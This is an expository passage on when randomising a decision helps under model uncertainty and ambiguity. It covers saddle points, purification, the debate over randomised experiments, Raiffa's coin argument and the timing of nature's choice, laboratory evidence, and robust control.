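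An investor can buy two independent assets, each equally likely to gain or lose a dollar. If she tosses a coin to choose one, she loses a dollar half the time, so the average of the worst half of outcomes is −1. If she holds half of each, she loses a dollar only a quarter of the time and breaks even half the time, which raises that average to −0.5.

### A saddle point in fixed rules

Alice cannot average the old treatment and the new drug, yet in her original table she still had no use for a coin, because the old treatment and the second model form a saddle point. In general, if action $i^*$ and model $m^*$ satisfy

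$$a_{i,m^*}\ \le\ a_{i^*,m^*}\ \le\ a_{i^*,m}\qquad\text{for all }i\text{ and }m,$$

the right-hand inequality means that $i^*$ guarantees $a_{i^*,m^*}$. The left-hand one means that no action yields more than this under $m^*$, so no lottery can average more under $m^*$ or guarantee more overall.

Not every table has such a pair, which is why the minimax theorem needs randomised rules. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that even the finite version fails without them. When Alice adds the rival drug, her best fixed choice guarantees 50 and her lottery guarantees 55. If she knew which model was true, she could always get at least 70.

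A gap of this sort does not prove that a lottery will help. In the quadratic example with every $u$ from −1 to 1 permitted, a decision-maker who knew $w$ could choose $u=-w$ and lose nothing. Without knowing $w$, the best guarantee is a loss of 1, which the fixed choice $u=0$ achieves. Nature, however, has to randomise to keep the expected loss from falling below 1. If it chooses $w=-1$ or $w=1$ with equal probability, the expected loss is $1+u^2$. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949) studied games with payoffs of this shape in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off*.

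A fixed rule does as well as any lottery over rules if its worst-case payoff across the models equals the best average payoff achievable under some prior over them, since no lottery can average more under that prior. When there are finitely many rules and models, the converse also holds, by the minimax theorem. Many robust control problems have a saddle point at every stage, so their solutions are fixed rules.

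### Signals that can replace the coin

A decision-maker who observes something before acting may be able to use the observation in place of a coin. Suppose Alice sees a laboratory reading $t$ between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to how well the treatments work. Under her first model every reading is equally likely, while under the second the density is $2t$, so high readings are more common. She wants to use the reading to give the full dose with probability 3/8 and the rival drug otherwise.

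She can give the full dose when the reading lies between 5/16 and 11/16. Under the first model this interval has probability 6/16, or 3/8. Under the second it has probability

$$\left(\tfrac{11}{16}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{5}{16}\right)^2=\tfrac{96}{256}=\tfrac38.$$

Her rule is now fixed, since each reading determines the treatment, but it still guarantees 55 recoveries per hundred. Replacing a coin with a signal in this way is called purification.

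Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, prove that such a replacement always exists if there are finitely many actions and models and the signal is atomless under each model. For a numerical reading, atomless means that no single value has positive probability. The proof has three steps:

1. Any randomised rule can be replaced by one that uses only finitely many different sets of odds and has the same overall probabilities under every model. The signals then fall into finitely many regions, with constant odds in each.
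2. By a theorem of the mathematician Liapounoff, each region contains a part with any desired share of its probability, and the share is the same under every model. Alice's interval is a part of this kind.
3. Dividing each region in proportion to its odds, and assigning one action to each part, gives a fixed rule with the same probabilities.

If the payoffs depend on the signal, a fixed rule can use each action as often as a randomised rule and still earn less. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, give an example with a signal spread evenly from 0 to 1. Action A pays 1 when the signal is below one half and nothing otherwise, while action B never pays. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 1/4 on average. A fixed rule that chooses B below one half and A above it uses each action just as often but earns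 nothing.

Khan and colleagues weight the probability of each signal by the payoff it brings and apply the theorem to the weighted measures as well. The resulting fixed rule matches the randomised rule's expected payoff and action frequencies under every model, and it almost never chooses an action that the randomised rule rules out at that signal. *On Dvoretzky--Wald--Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extends purification from finite lists of actions to very general decision sets.

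The restriction to a finite list of models matters. If nature may choose any distribution for the laboratory reading, it can put every reading inside Alice's interval, and no interval will have the same probability under all the models. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, show that a fixed rule can still solve the worst-case problem if part of the signal varies continuously in a way nature cannot affect. In one of their examples, the signal has two coordinates. Nature controls the spread of the first, but the second is uniform whatever nature does, so the decision-maker can use it as the coin.

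Purification weakens the case for banning lotteries in treatment choice. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers planners who dislike randomised rules because they are inconvenient or because similar people may receive different treatments. Fixed rules can come arbitrarily close to the risks of the best randomised rule, so the paper argues that there is little value in searching among fixed rules unless the planner also restricts them to a reasonable class. Alice's interval shows why the restriction matters, since a patient refused a drug because of an irrelevant laboratory reading would have much the same complaint as one refused it by a coin toss.

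### An exception with known probabilities

Randomising can also help when the probabilities are known, if the decision-maker judges payoffs by something other than expected value. One such criterion is mean semi-variance,

$$\rho(X)=-\mathbb{E}[X]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[X]-X)_+^2\big],$$

where lower is better and the plus sign means that only outcomes below the average count towards the squared term. In their 2016 draft, Delage and colleagues apply it to five projects whose two outcomes are equally likely. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, differ from those in the earlier project example.

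| Choice | Low value | High value | Expected value | Mean semi-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | −0.61 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.1500 |
| Project 2 | −0.55 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 0.0750 |
| Project 3 | −0.34 | 2.95 | 1.30 | 0.0500 |
| Project 4 | −0.08 | 3.93 | 1.93 | 0.0750 |
| Project 5 | 0.22 | 4.85 | 2.53 | 0.1500 |
| Project 1 with probability 63%, project 5 with probability 37% | – | – | 1.01 | −0.0540 |

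The best single choice is project 3, with a risk of 0.0500. But the best lottery mixes projects 1 and 5, the two worst by this criterion, and has a risk of −0.0540.

The criterion measures shortfalls from the average of whatever the manager chooses, and mixing changes that average. If the manager chooses project 5 alone, its low outcome falls 2.32 short of the average. In the mixture, the average is 1.01, so the same outcome falls 0.79 short, and squaring the shortfalls makes the difference much larger. Project 1's low outcome falls further short in the mixture than it does alone, but not by enough to cancel the improvement.

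This is a poor reason to randomise, because Project 5 has both the highest low value and the highest high value, and a manager who simply preferred more money to less would choose it. But the exception also arises for criteria that never penalise higher payoffs. Mean semi-deviation takes the square root of the squared term, and if the weight on that root is at most one, it never ranks a project as riskier for paying more in every outcome. Yet Delage and colleagues give two gambles with risks of about 1.00 each whose even mixture has a risk of 0.99.

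The property that rules out such gains is mixture-quasiconcavity. A risk measure has it if, for any two payoff distributions $F$ and $G$ and any $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\rho(\theta F+(1-\theta)G)\ \ge\ \min\{\rho(F),\rho(G)\}.$$

In words, a lottery between two options is never less risky than the safer option. The same then holds for lotteries over any number of options, so the safest fixed choice is always at least as good as randomising, even when the options can't be blended. This property differs from convexity of the risk measure, which concerns averaging two payoffs within each outcome, as the investor did by holding half of each asset.

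Expected loss has the property because it is linear. So does expected loss plus a positive multiple $\alpha$ of the variance. If the options have means $\mu_F$ and $\mu_G$, the lottery's risk is

$$\theta\rho(F)+(1-\theta)\rho(G)+\alpha\theta(1-\theta)(\mu_F-\mu_G)^2,$$

which is at least the weighted average of the two separate risks. The average of the worst half of outcomes also qualifies, and under this measure mixing can be strictly harmful. A certain loss of one dollar has a risk of 1, as does a one-in-four chance of losing two dollars. A fair coin toss between them has a risk of 1.25, because the worst half of its outcomes contains all the two-dollar losses and none of the cases with no loss.

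Randomising can still bring gains under ambiguity. Expected value satisfies mixture-quasiconcavity when there is a single known urn, but the worst-case value over all urns does not, which is why tossing a fair coin could beat naming either colour.

### The dispute over randomised experiments

Randomised controlled trials are the best-known use of randomisation in science, and the argument from a single prior seems to count against them. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, makes this case with an experiment on four people who score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some relevant measure before treatment. The experimenter treats some of them, estimates the effect by comparing the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups, and wants to minimise the expected squared error of that estimate.

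In Kasy's first model, a person's outcome is the initial score, plus 1 if treated, plus random noise with variance 1. The second model replaces the score with minus its square. The table gives the expected squared error when the experimenter draws at random from different sets of assignments.

| Assignments in the draw | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All except treating everyone or no one | 3.2 | 20.6 |
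| Two treated, two untreated | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| One treated from each neighbouring pair | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Only the two that balance average scores | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each restriction removes assignments with above-average error, so the average error falls. The last design treats either the two middle people or the two at the ends. Since these assignments have equal errors, Kasy accepts a coin toss between them. With many continuous measurements, however, there is generally only one best assignment, apart from swapping the two groups, and further randomising only adds error. Kasy recommends choosing a prior over models and searching for the assignment with the lowest expected error.

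With these two models, randomising does not help even an experimenter who wants to minimise the worst-case error, though the best assignment changes. Treating only the person with a score of 2 has an expected squared error of 1.78 under both models, and no assignment does better under the second. This is a saddle point in fixed rules, so a worst-case experimenter who considered only these models would choose that unbalanced assignment.

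Randomising becomes useful when the experimenter worries about unmeasured traits. Suppose that, with or without treatment, ten of twenty patients will recover and the other ten will not. For any fixed assignment of ten patients to treatment, there is a model in which those ten are exactly the ones who will recover, so a useless drug appears to work perfectly. If the experimenter draws the ten at random, the chance of picking exactly the ten who will recover is 1 in 184,756, whichever patients they are.

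Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, build a general theory around this concern. Their experimenter runs a trial, then chooses one of two policies for everyone. The experimenter has a prior $h_0$ but must also satisfy an audience whose members hold different priors, collected in a set $H$. The audience might be a drug regulator or a journal's referees, or it might stand for the experimenter's own doubts. The design should maximise

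$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h_0}[u]+(1-\lambda)\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}_h[u],$$

where $u$ is the success rate of the policy chosen after the trial and $\lambda$ is the weight on the experimenter's own prior.

When $\lambda$ is 1, a fixed design is optimal, as Kasy argues. Banerjee and colleagues show that for almost every prior under which each data point is useful, a fixed design remains strictly best when $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. But for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, a randomised design is strictly best once the sample is large enough. With $N$ participants, the standard randomised trial falls short of the best attainable success rate by at most $\sqrt{1/N}$, while every fixed design falls short by more than $(1-\lambda)\xi$, where $\xi$ measures how much someone in the audience thinks a fixed trial could leave unresolved.

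In their example, $\xi$ is 1/8. Any fixed assignment withholds at least one of the two treatments from at least half of the participants. A sceptic can believe that the withheld treatment is equally likely to always work or never work for the people who did not get it, and that every other success rate is one half. The sceptic then learns nothing from the trial about which policy is better, and the expected success rate is 1/2 instead of the 5/8 that full knowledge would allow. If the experimenter gives the audience half the weight, these bounds imply that randomising is optimal with more than 256 participants. If the audience gets a tenth, the threshold is 6,400.

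The result depends on sceptics always having enough to doubt. If the number of types of people stayed the same while the sample grew, a fixed design could eventually try both treatments on every type and settle their doubts. The audience must also believe there is something to learn, because someone certain that both treatments fail would see no value in any trial. Banerjee and colleagues show that minimising regret avoids this second problem, since such a person would have nothing to regret.

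Kasy claims that the case against randomising holds for the worst-case criterion as well as for Bayesian averages. But he finds the worst model separately for each assignment and then averages over the random draw. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this amounts to picking the worst model after seeing the draw, which makes randomising useless. In their own analysis, they pick the worst model before the draw.

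Some objections do not rely on a worst case. *Randomization in Experimental Design* argues that the Bayesian case against randomising rests on a faulty analysis going back at least to Wald, and that randomising can raise expected utility by preventing hidden differences between people from influencing the experimenter's choice of allocation. Kasy responds to the usual concern about bias by arguing that an assignment based only on recorded measurements cannot depend on anything else about the participants. This answers the objection only for experimenters who actually follow such a rule.

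Neither side thinks a single random draw is always good enough. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, finds that random allocation typically leaves considerable differences between the groups in small and medium-sized samples. One remedy, which Kasy suggests as a practical way to find a good assignment, is to draw many assignments at random and keep the most balanced. The best of 500 draws has more than a 99 per cent chance of being among the top 1 per cent of all assignments.

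Banerjee and colleagues accept some redrawing too. With $K$ draws, their upper bound on the shortfall is $2\sqrt{\ln K/N}$, which grows slowly with $K$. Going from 100 draws to 500 raises it by about 16 per cent. But if the experimenter keeps redrawing until the groups match almost perfectly, very few assignments may qualify, and the design becomes nearly fixed. Their rule of thumb is to make no more draws than there are participants, and never more than 100.

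## Whether nature chooses before or after the coin lands

Kasy disagrees with Banerjee and colleagues about randomised experiments partly because they make different assumptions about whether nature chooses before or after the random draw. Economists have argued over this timing since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg published his thought experiments about bets on urns and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that anyone could remove the difficulty by tossing a coin.

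### Raiffa's argument

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) uses a version of Ellsberg's bets that avoids ties. One box holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow, in unknown numbers. The player names white, green or yellow, someone draws a ball from each box, and the player wins a prize if either ball is that colour.

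Many people name white. No prior justifies this, because anyone who gives green a chance of 49 per cent or less must give yellow at least 51 per cent, and should name yellow. People who name white seem to be avoiding the box with unknown contents, a tendency called ambiguity aversion.

Applied to these boxes, Raiffa's reply has four steps:

1. The player can toss a fair coin, if only in the imagination, and name green on heads and yellow on tails.
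2. The coin has no connection with the boxes. Whether the ball from the second box is green or yellow, the player has named its colour with probability one half.
3. The toss therefore wins 50 per cent of the time whichever ball comes up, while white wins 49 per cent of the time. An option with a better chance in every case is the better option, so nobody should name white.
4. A player with no reason to favour green over yellow is indifferent between them, and a toss between two equally good bets is exactly as good as either. Since the toss is an even chance, naming green outright must also be as good as an even chance, and so must naming yellow.

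The four steps together imply that ambiguity should not trouble anyone, but someone who dislikes ambiguity can accept the first three and reject the fourth. The fourth step requires that a mixture of two equally good bets is never better than both. With the two-colour urn, naming red and naming blue each have a worst-case value of −1, but tossing a coin to choose between them is better, with a worst-case value of 0.

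Without that step, the argument shows only that white is a bad choice for someone who has a coin and will obey the toss. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore conclude that, in the standard models of ambiguity aversion, a person may choose white if the toss is not an option, but not if the options include the toss and a commitment to obey it.

### Two orders of events

Raiffa's second step considers the ball first and the coin afterwards. Considering the coin first is less comforting. The player then holds a bet on green if the coin lands heads, or on yellow if it lands tails, and there may be no balls of that colour. Either way, the player has the kind of bet that the toss was meant to replace.

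Saito (2011) answers Raiffa along these lines in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*. A coin toss made before the state of the world is settled can protect the player only when judged before the toss. If the player tosses the coin afterwards, it still protects them once the state is settled, because the only uncertainty left is the coin, whose odds are known.

Economists call the early toss ex ante randomisation and the late one ex post randomisation. In the early case, the coin selects a bet whose payoff still depends on the state. In the late case, the player faces known odds in every state.

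The two orders give different values for the urn bet. With a share $q$ of red balls, naming red has an expected payoff of $1-2q$ and naming blue has $2q-1$. If nature fills the urn before a fair toss, the same $q$ applies to heads and tails, so the two payoffs cancel and the worst-case value is 0. If nature fills the urn after seeing the toss, it can choose a different $q$ for each result:

$$\tfrac12\min_q(1-2q)+\tfrac12\min_q(2q-1)=-1.$$

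The coin is then worth no more than naming a colour outright. The same is true for any table of payoffs. If $a_{ij}$ is the payoff of action $i$ under model $j$, a lottery that picks action $i$ with probability $x_i$ is worth

$$\sum_i x_i\min_j a_{ij}\ \le\ \max_i\min_j a_{ij},$$

so against a nature that moves last, the gain from randomising is always zero.

A decision-maker with a single prior can ignore the order, since averaging over the coin and then over the models gives the same number as averaging over the models first. Perhaps for this reason, the framework most economists use, which Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, has the coin land after nature chooses the state. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, object that this rules out plausible choices by people who dislike ambiguity, and they reverse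 the order.

### What nature knows matters more than the clock

A coin can still help when nature chooses after it lands, provided nature cannot see the result. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who deliberately leaves a contract vague. The worker judges each way of doing the job by the worst payment rule the contract allows. The actual rule is settled only after the worker acts, but the employer cannot observe what the worker did.

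An invented example shows how the vagueness helps. Careful work costs the worker $40 in effort and produces result A or result B with equal probability. Two shortcuts cost nothing. One produces A with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, and the other does the same with B. A clear contract has to pay $100 for either result so that careful work is worth $60 to the worker, the same as a shortcut.

Now suppose the contract pays $80 for only one of the two results, without specifying which. Each shortcut earns nothing in the worst case. Careful work earns $40 on average under either reading, which covers the effort. The worker is therefore willing to do it, and the employer pays $40 on average instead of $100.

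A worker can undo this by tossing a coin to choose between the shortcuts. The toss produces the rewarded result with probability 0.3 under either reading, which is worth $24. To make careful work equally attractive, the employer has to raise the promise to $200. The average payment is then $100, the same as under the clear contract. Dütting and colleagues prove that the employer's advantage always disappears if the worker can randomise, although it can be arbitrarily large if the worker can't.

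In medicine, the coin toss usually can't affect which treatment works. Which of the two x-pox treatments works was already settled before anyone tossed the coin, so the patient really does have an even chance of survival. But a burglar who watches a guard choose a route can wait for that choice before acting. The order in the formula should depend on which of these situations the decision-maker judges they are in.

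### Models with a place for both orders

The best-known model of ambiguity aversion is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. It scores each option by its expected utility under the worst model in a set. Under one of its axioms, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, but this mixing happens after the state is settled. Valuing an early toss requires an extra rule. A natural one is to score each option by its own worst model and then average over the toss, which gives −1 for the urn bet. A person who follows this rule is neutral towards early tosses and gains only from late ones.

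Other models allow for something in between. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own risk*, describe the model that Saito published in 2015 as a weighted combination of the two calculations. If the person puts weight $d$ on the calculation in which nature moves first, the coin in the urn bet is worth

$$d\cdot 0+(1-d)\cdot(-1)=-(1-d).$$

Any positive weight therefore makes the coin better than naming a colour, though it removes the ambiguity completely only when $d$ is 1.

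Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, let nature move twice. Before the person acts, nature picks a scenario $M$, which is itself a set of models, from a collection $\mathcal M$. After the person acts, it picks one model $\mu$ from that scenario. If $P$ is a lottery over options $f$, and $u$ measures how good the outcomes are, the lottery is worth

$$V(P)=\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{f\sim P}\Big[\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb E_\mu[u(f)]\Big].$$

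The inner minimum finds the worst model for each option separately, as if nature chose after seeing the toss. The expectation then averages these worst cases over the toss, and the outer minimum finds the worst scenario for the lottery as a whole, as if nature chose before the toss. Randomising can therefore protect against nature's earlier choice but not its later one.

An urn that someone fills in two stages makes this concrete. Somebody puts in 40 balls of unknown colours before the toss, and somebody who has seen the toss adds another 60. If $r$ of the first 40 are red, the final share of red balls can be anything from $r/100$ to $(r+60)/100$. After heads for red, the worst addition is 60 red balls, and after tails for blue it is 60 blue ones, so the toss is worth

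$$\tfrac12\Big(1-2\,\tfrac{r+60}{100}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(2\,\tfrac{r}{100}-1\Big)=-0.6.$$

The answer is the same for every $r$. Naming either colour outright is still worth −1, because all 100 balls might have that colour. The coin recovers 40 cents, in proportion to the part of the urn that was already full. Saito's formula with $d=0.4$ gives the same figure.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, take the opposite view of early tosses and model a person who dislikes them. Their example involves bets on the temperature in two unfamiliar cities, Athens and Beijing. Someone who bets on Athens needs to think only about Athens. If a coin will decide between the two bets, both cities matter, yet the person will end up with one ambiguous bet all the same. The toss adds things to worry about and removes none. They value a lottery by

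$$V(P)=\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{f\sim P}\Big[\min_{\mu\in M}\mathbb E_\mu[u(f)]\Big]-c(M)\Big\}.$$

Here the person, rather than nature, picks the set of models $M$. This might represent effort to rule out far-fetched models, or a degree of wishful thinking. A smaller set is more favourable, but its cost $c(M)$ is at least as high. The person then scores each option by its worst model in the chosen set, averages over the toss and subtracts the cost. The same set applies to every option in the lottery, so it cannot suit each of them as well as a set chosen for that option alone.

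In one of their examples there are two states, and the person can adopt, at no cost, any range of probabilities for the first state that has width 1/2. A bet that pays 1 in the first state is worth 1/2, because the person adopts the range from 1/2 to 1. The opposite bet is also worth 1/2, with the range from 0 to 1/2. With an early toss between the two bets, the person must use the same range for both. If that range starts at $s$, the bets' worst-case values are $s$ and $1/2-s$, which average 1/4 for every $s$. A late toss pays 1/2 on average in each state, so it is still worth 1/2.

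When choosing between single options, this person makes exactly the same choices as someone who is sure that both states are equally likely. The two differ only when a coin is tossed first, so only an experiment that includes such tosses could tell them apart.

### Opponents who watch the coin

Computer scientists met the same issue in online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. A standard example is a computer whose fast memory holds 100 pages. When the computer needs a page that is not there, it must fetch that page and discard another. An opponent who knows the program can make any fixed rule fetch at least 100 times as many pages as the best plan in hindsight. A well-chosen randomised rule reduces the average number of fetches to about 5.2 times that of the best plan.

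The figure of 5.2 assumes an oblivious opponent, who knows the program but must fix the whole list of requests before any coin is tossed. Shai Ben-David, Allan Borodin and colleagues, in *On the Power of Randomization in On-Line Algorithms* (1994), also considered an adaptive opponent, who sees the result of each toss before making the next request. If the opponent's costs are worked out in hindsight, randomising gains nothing, because whenever a randomised algorithm keeps within some multiple of the best plan against all such opponents, a fixed algorithm can do so too.

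The proof treats the problem as a game like chess, in which both sides can see everything that has happened so far. If no fixed algorithm can win such a game, the opponent has a strategy that defeats every possible series of answers. A randomised algorithm produces one of these series however its coins land, so the same strategy defeats it too.

In this setting, the algorithm sees each request before it answers. The only thing it doesn't know is the later requests, which the adaptive opponent has not yet chosen. Randomising can protect only against something that nature has already fixed and the decision-maker cannot see, such as the contents of an urn filled before the coin toss.

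In a sequence of bets, it therefore matters how long each coin flip stays secret. In a series of ten one-dollar urn bets, for example, an opponent might fill each urn just before the bet on it, after seeing every earlier bet and every coin flip already made public.

| How the player randomises | Expected total in dollars |
|---|---|
| One coin, shown to everyone at the start, picks all ten colours | −10 |
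| One secret coin picks red throughout or blue throughout | −9 |
| Ten secret coins, tossed at the start, with one revealed at each bet | 0 |
| A fresh coin at each bet, after the urn is full | 0 |

A coin toss shown at the start gives no protection, because the opponent then knows every colour the player will bet on and fills each urn accordingly. A single secret toss protects only the first bet, because that bet reveals the rest of the plan. Ten coins tossed in advance protect as well as ten fresh ones if nobody can see them. This fits Kuhn's result that one draw among complete plans can match separate draws at each step, but that result does not help a player whose opponent sees the initial draw and can respond to it.

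If the opponent had to fill all ten urns before the start, even the coin on public view would bring the expected total to zero, because the player would win by naming blue throughout whatever they would lose by naming red throughout. But the outcome would be riskier than with fresh coins. With ten all-red urns, the player would win or lose the full ten dollars.

### Keeping to what the coin decided

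Even when nature cannot react, the player may not want to follow the coin toss. If the toss comes up green and the player then judges that bet by its worst case, green guarantees no chance of winning, whereas white wins 49 per cent of the time. Tossing the coin again looks better than either bet. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that such a player might keep tossing forever, or give up and bet on white.

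The manager with five projects had the same temptation to abandon the draw. Delage and colleagues note that this temptation also arises when the probabilities are known, if the decision-maker uses a criterion that rewards mixing, such as mean semi-variance.

Akita and Nakamura regard such reversals as a drawback of any model in which people like early tosses. In such a model, a person can prefer white to green and green to yellow, yet like a toss between green and yellow more than white, even though either result leaves them with something they like less than white. This never happens in their own model, because people there never like a toss between two options more than the option they prefer.

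In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina defends people who want to toss a coin and then keep to the result. He imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins. Benjamin, who has read Raiffa, reminds his mother that she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. The mother can reasonably refuse, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

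Machina argues that it is a mistake to evaluate the remaining options as though the toss had never happened. A player holding a bet on green can likewise reason that the toss was worth making because it could just as easily have led to a bet on yellow. This reasoning requires the player to give weight to a result that did not occur. People who think only what can still happen should matter will reject it, along with the claim that the toss protected the player.

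A less philosophical reply compares two habits. A player who always tosses the coin and obeys it wins half the time, while one who always tosses it but then names white wins 49 per cent of the time. The second habit is worse whatever the mix of green and yellow balls in the second box, so even a very cautious player has a reason to commit to obeying the coin before tossing it.

Delage and colleagues suggest binding the player with devices such as contracts with penalties. A simpler way is to have somebody else toss the coin after the balls have been drawn, so that the player never holds an ambiguous bet they can still change.

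A player bound in this way is hard to recognise as ambiguity-averse. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kuzmics, based on a theorem of Wald's, that a single prior can always explain the choices of someone who can randomise, keeps to the result and never picks a dominated option. For example, Alice's lottery between the full dose and the rival drug is also a best choice for someone who thinks both models equally likely.

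### What people do in the laboratory

Ambiguity aversion can be hard to recognise in experiments because economists often ask participants for several choices and pay for one of them, picked at random. Participants who notice that this random pick can serve as Raiffa's coin may appear indifferent to ambiguity when they are not. Baillon and colleagues tested whether this happens.

Their participants saw two bags with two chips each. The known bag contained one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag could contain any combination of the two colours. A correct bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag gave up money to avoid ambiguity. One group picked a colour and then made a single choice of bag. The other groups chose a bag for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted.

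| Group | Order of events | Participants | Always chose the known bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Choice, chips | 84 | 50% |
| Die first | Die, choices, chips | 87 | 28.7% |
| Die last | Choices, chips, die | 87 | 25.3% |

With two choices, picking the unknown bag both times gives an even chance of €10.20, whichever chip comes out. Picking the known bag both times gives an even chance of only €10. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as one problem and used the die as a hedge, while the other half treated each choice separately. The results hardly changed when another 176 people faced six choices instead of two.

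Careless answers could also produce 50 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the others, but they would have made all four combinations of bags about equally common. When the die came last, 35 people chose the unknown bag twice, 22 chose the known bag twice, and 24 and 6 chose the two mixed combinations. Baillon and colleagues concede that some participants may have followed a simple rule of thumb rather than deliberately hedging.

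The researchers had expected the order to matter. When the die is rolled first, each participant already holds a sealed envelope containing the choice that counts, and someone who reasons from that point should avoid the unknown bag as often as people in the single-choice group. But the two orders gave nearly the same result, and the small difference could easily be chance ($p=0.73$).

In both groups, the experimenters had filled the unknown bag before anyone arrived. A follow-up with 215 people tested whether it matters when nature fixes the contents, as it does in Saito's model and in Ke and Zhang's. In some groups, the experimenters filled the bag only after each participant had drawn the envelope. If these models describe how participants reason, the envelope should then have stopped working as a hedge, and choices should have matched those of people who made a single choice.

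The share who chose the known bag throughout was still about 11 percentage points lower than in the single-choice groups, though the evidence for a difference is weak ($p=0.093$). The pandemic had stopped the study before it reached its planned 80 people per group. Baillon and colleagues estimate that roughly a quarter of the ambiguity-averse participants ignored the order, and that the rest behaved in line with either Saito's and Ke and Zhang's models or a habit of treating each choice separately. They also found no sign that people randomised in their heads, as those who made a single choice behaved much the same whether the experimenters filled the bag before or after it.

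Participants have shown less interest in the coin when experiments offer it openly. According to Baillon and colleagues, Dominiak and Schnedler reported in 2011 that only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse participants also liked randomising. Participants in that study were paid for every decision, at stakes of ten cents, so they may already have been hedging across decisions.

Kuzmics and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each of their 364 participants only one choice, with a $10 prize, between the boxes of white, red, green and yellow balls. In half of the experiment, participants could also bet on a coin, which a third person would toss after the balls were drawn. Some participants first watched one or two short videos. One presented Raiffa's reasoning, which starts from the colour of the ball and finds an even chance of winning whatever the colour. The other started from the coin and showed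 that the chance of winning was unknown after either result.

| Videos watched | Named white, no coin on offer | Named white, coin on offer | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's reasoning | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| The opposing reasoning | – | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos changed what people chose without adding any facts about the prizes, so many participants had probably not understood the bets from the instructions alone. After both videos, far fewer people named white when the coin was on offer than when it was not. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that people find ambiguity aversion reasonable on reflection and would like a way to commit to a coin. However, they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, and without the coin on offer, the change in choices after both videos could be due to chance ($p=0.142$).

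It is hard to explain why 23 per cent still named white. Because the toss came last, the coin gave an even chance in every model of ambiguity aversion discussed here, including those in which timing matters.

A smaller experiment removed the need for a coin. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) drew two balls with replacement from the green and yellow box and showed them to 27 participants. Before the draws, participants had to say which colour they would name after each of the four possible results. They made all their decisions at once, so nobody could go back on a plan.

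Green then yellow and yellow then green are equally likely whatever the box contains, so these two results work like the two sides of a fair coin. When either occurs, naming green after one and yellow after the other wins half the time, while naming white after both wins 49 per cent of the time. Seventeen of the 27 participants named white after both, and one other chose a different dominated plan. With so few people, the true share who choose dominated plans could be anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent. Of the 17 who named white, 15 said they would also have done so without the two preliminary draws. Difficulty in keeping to a coin toss cannot explain their choices, because the experimenters carried out the chosen plans.

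## Robust control and why its rules are usually fixed

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or chemical plants also prepare for the worst model in a set, an approach called robust control. Economists have borrowed it for problems such as setting interest rates. Robust controllers almost never randomise. A typical one measures the state of the system and applies one definite correction. The rules are fixed mainly because the actions are quantities, which the controller can adjust by any amount.

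### Charging nature for disturbances

Robust control treats errors in the model as disturbances. If $x_t$ is the deviation of a temperature from its target and $u_t$ is the correction, the nominal model might predict a next deviation of $Ax_t+Bu_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are known numbers. The actual deviation is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $w_t$ contains whatever the model leaves out. Nature chooses the disturbances to do as much harm as possible, but pays a price for them. The controller minimises, and nature maximises,

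$$\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2-\theta w_t^2\big).$$

The controller thus pays for large deviations and large corrections, while nature pays $\theta$ for each unit of squared disturbance.

If $\theta$ is too low, nature can make the sum infinite whatever the controller does. The aim of H-infinity control is to find the lowest $\theta$ at which a rule can prevent this. If the system starts on target, such a rule keeps the total of squared deviations and corrections within $\theta$ times the total squared disturbance, for every disturbance. The method is named after the H-infinity norm, a measure of how strongly a system amplifies disturbances.

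Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, apply the method to a two-equation model of the American economy. The central bank sets the interest rate by putting weights on inflation and on the output gap (actual minus potential output). It does not have to separate errors in the model from ordinary shocks, because $w_t$ covers both. Onatski and Stock also describe a family of rules that runs from ordinary control, which takes the nominal model as correct, to H-infinity control.

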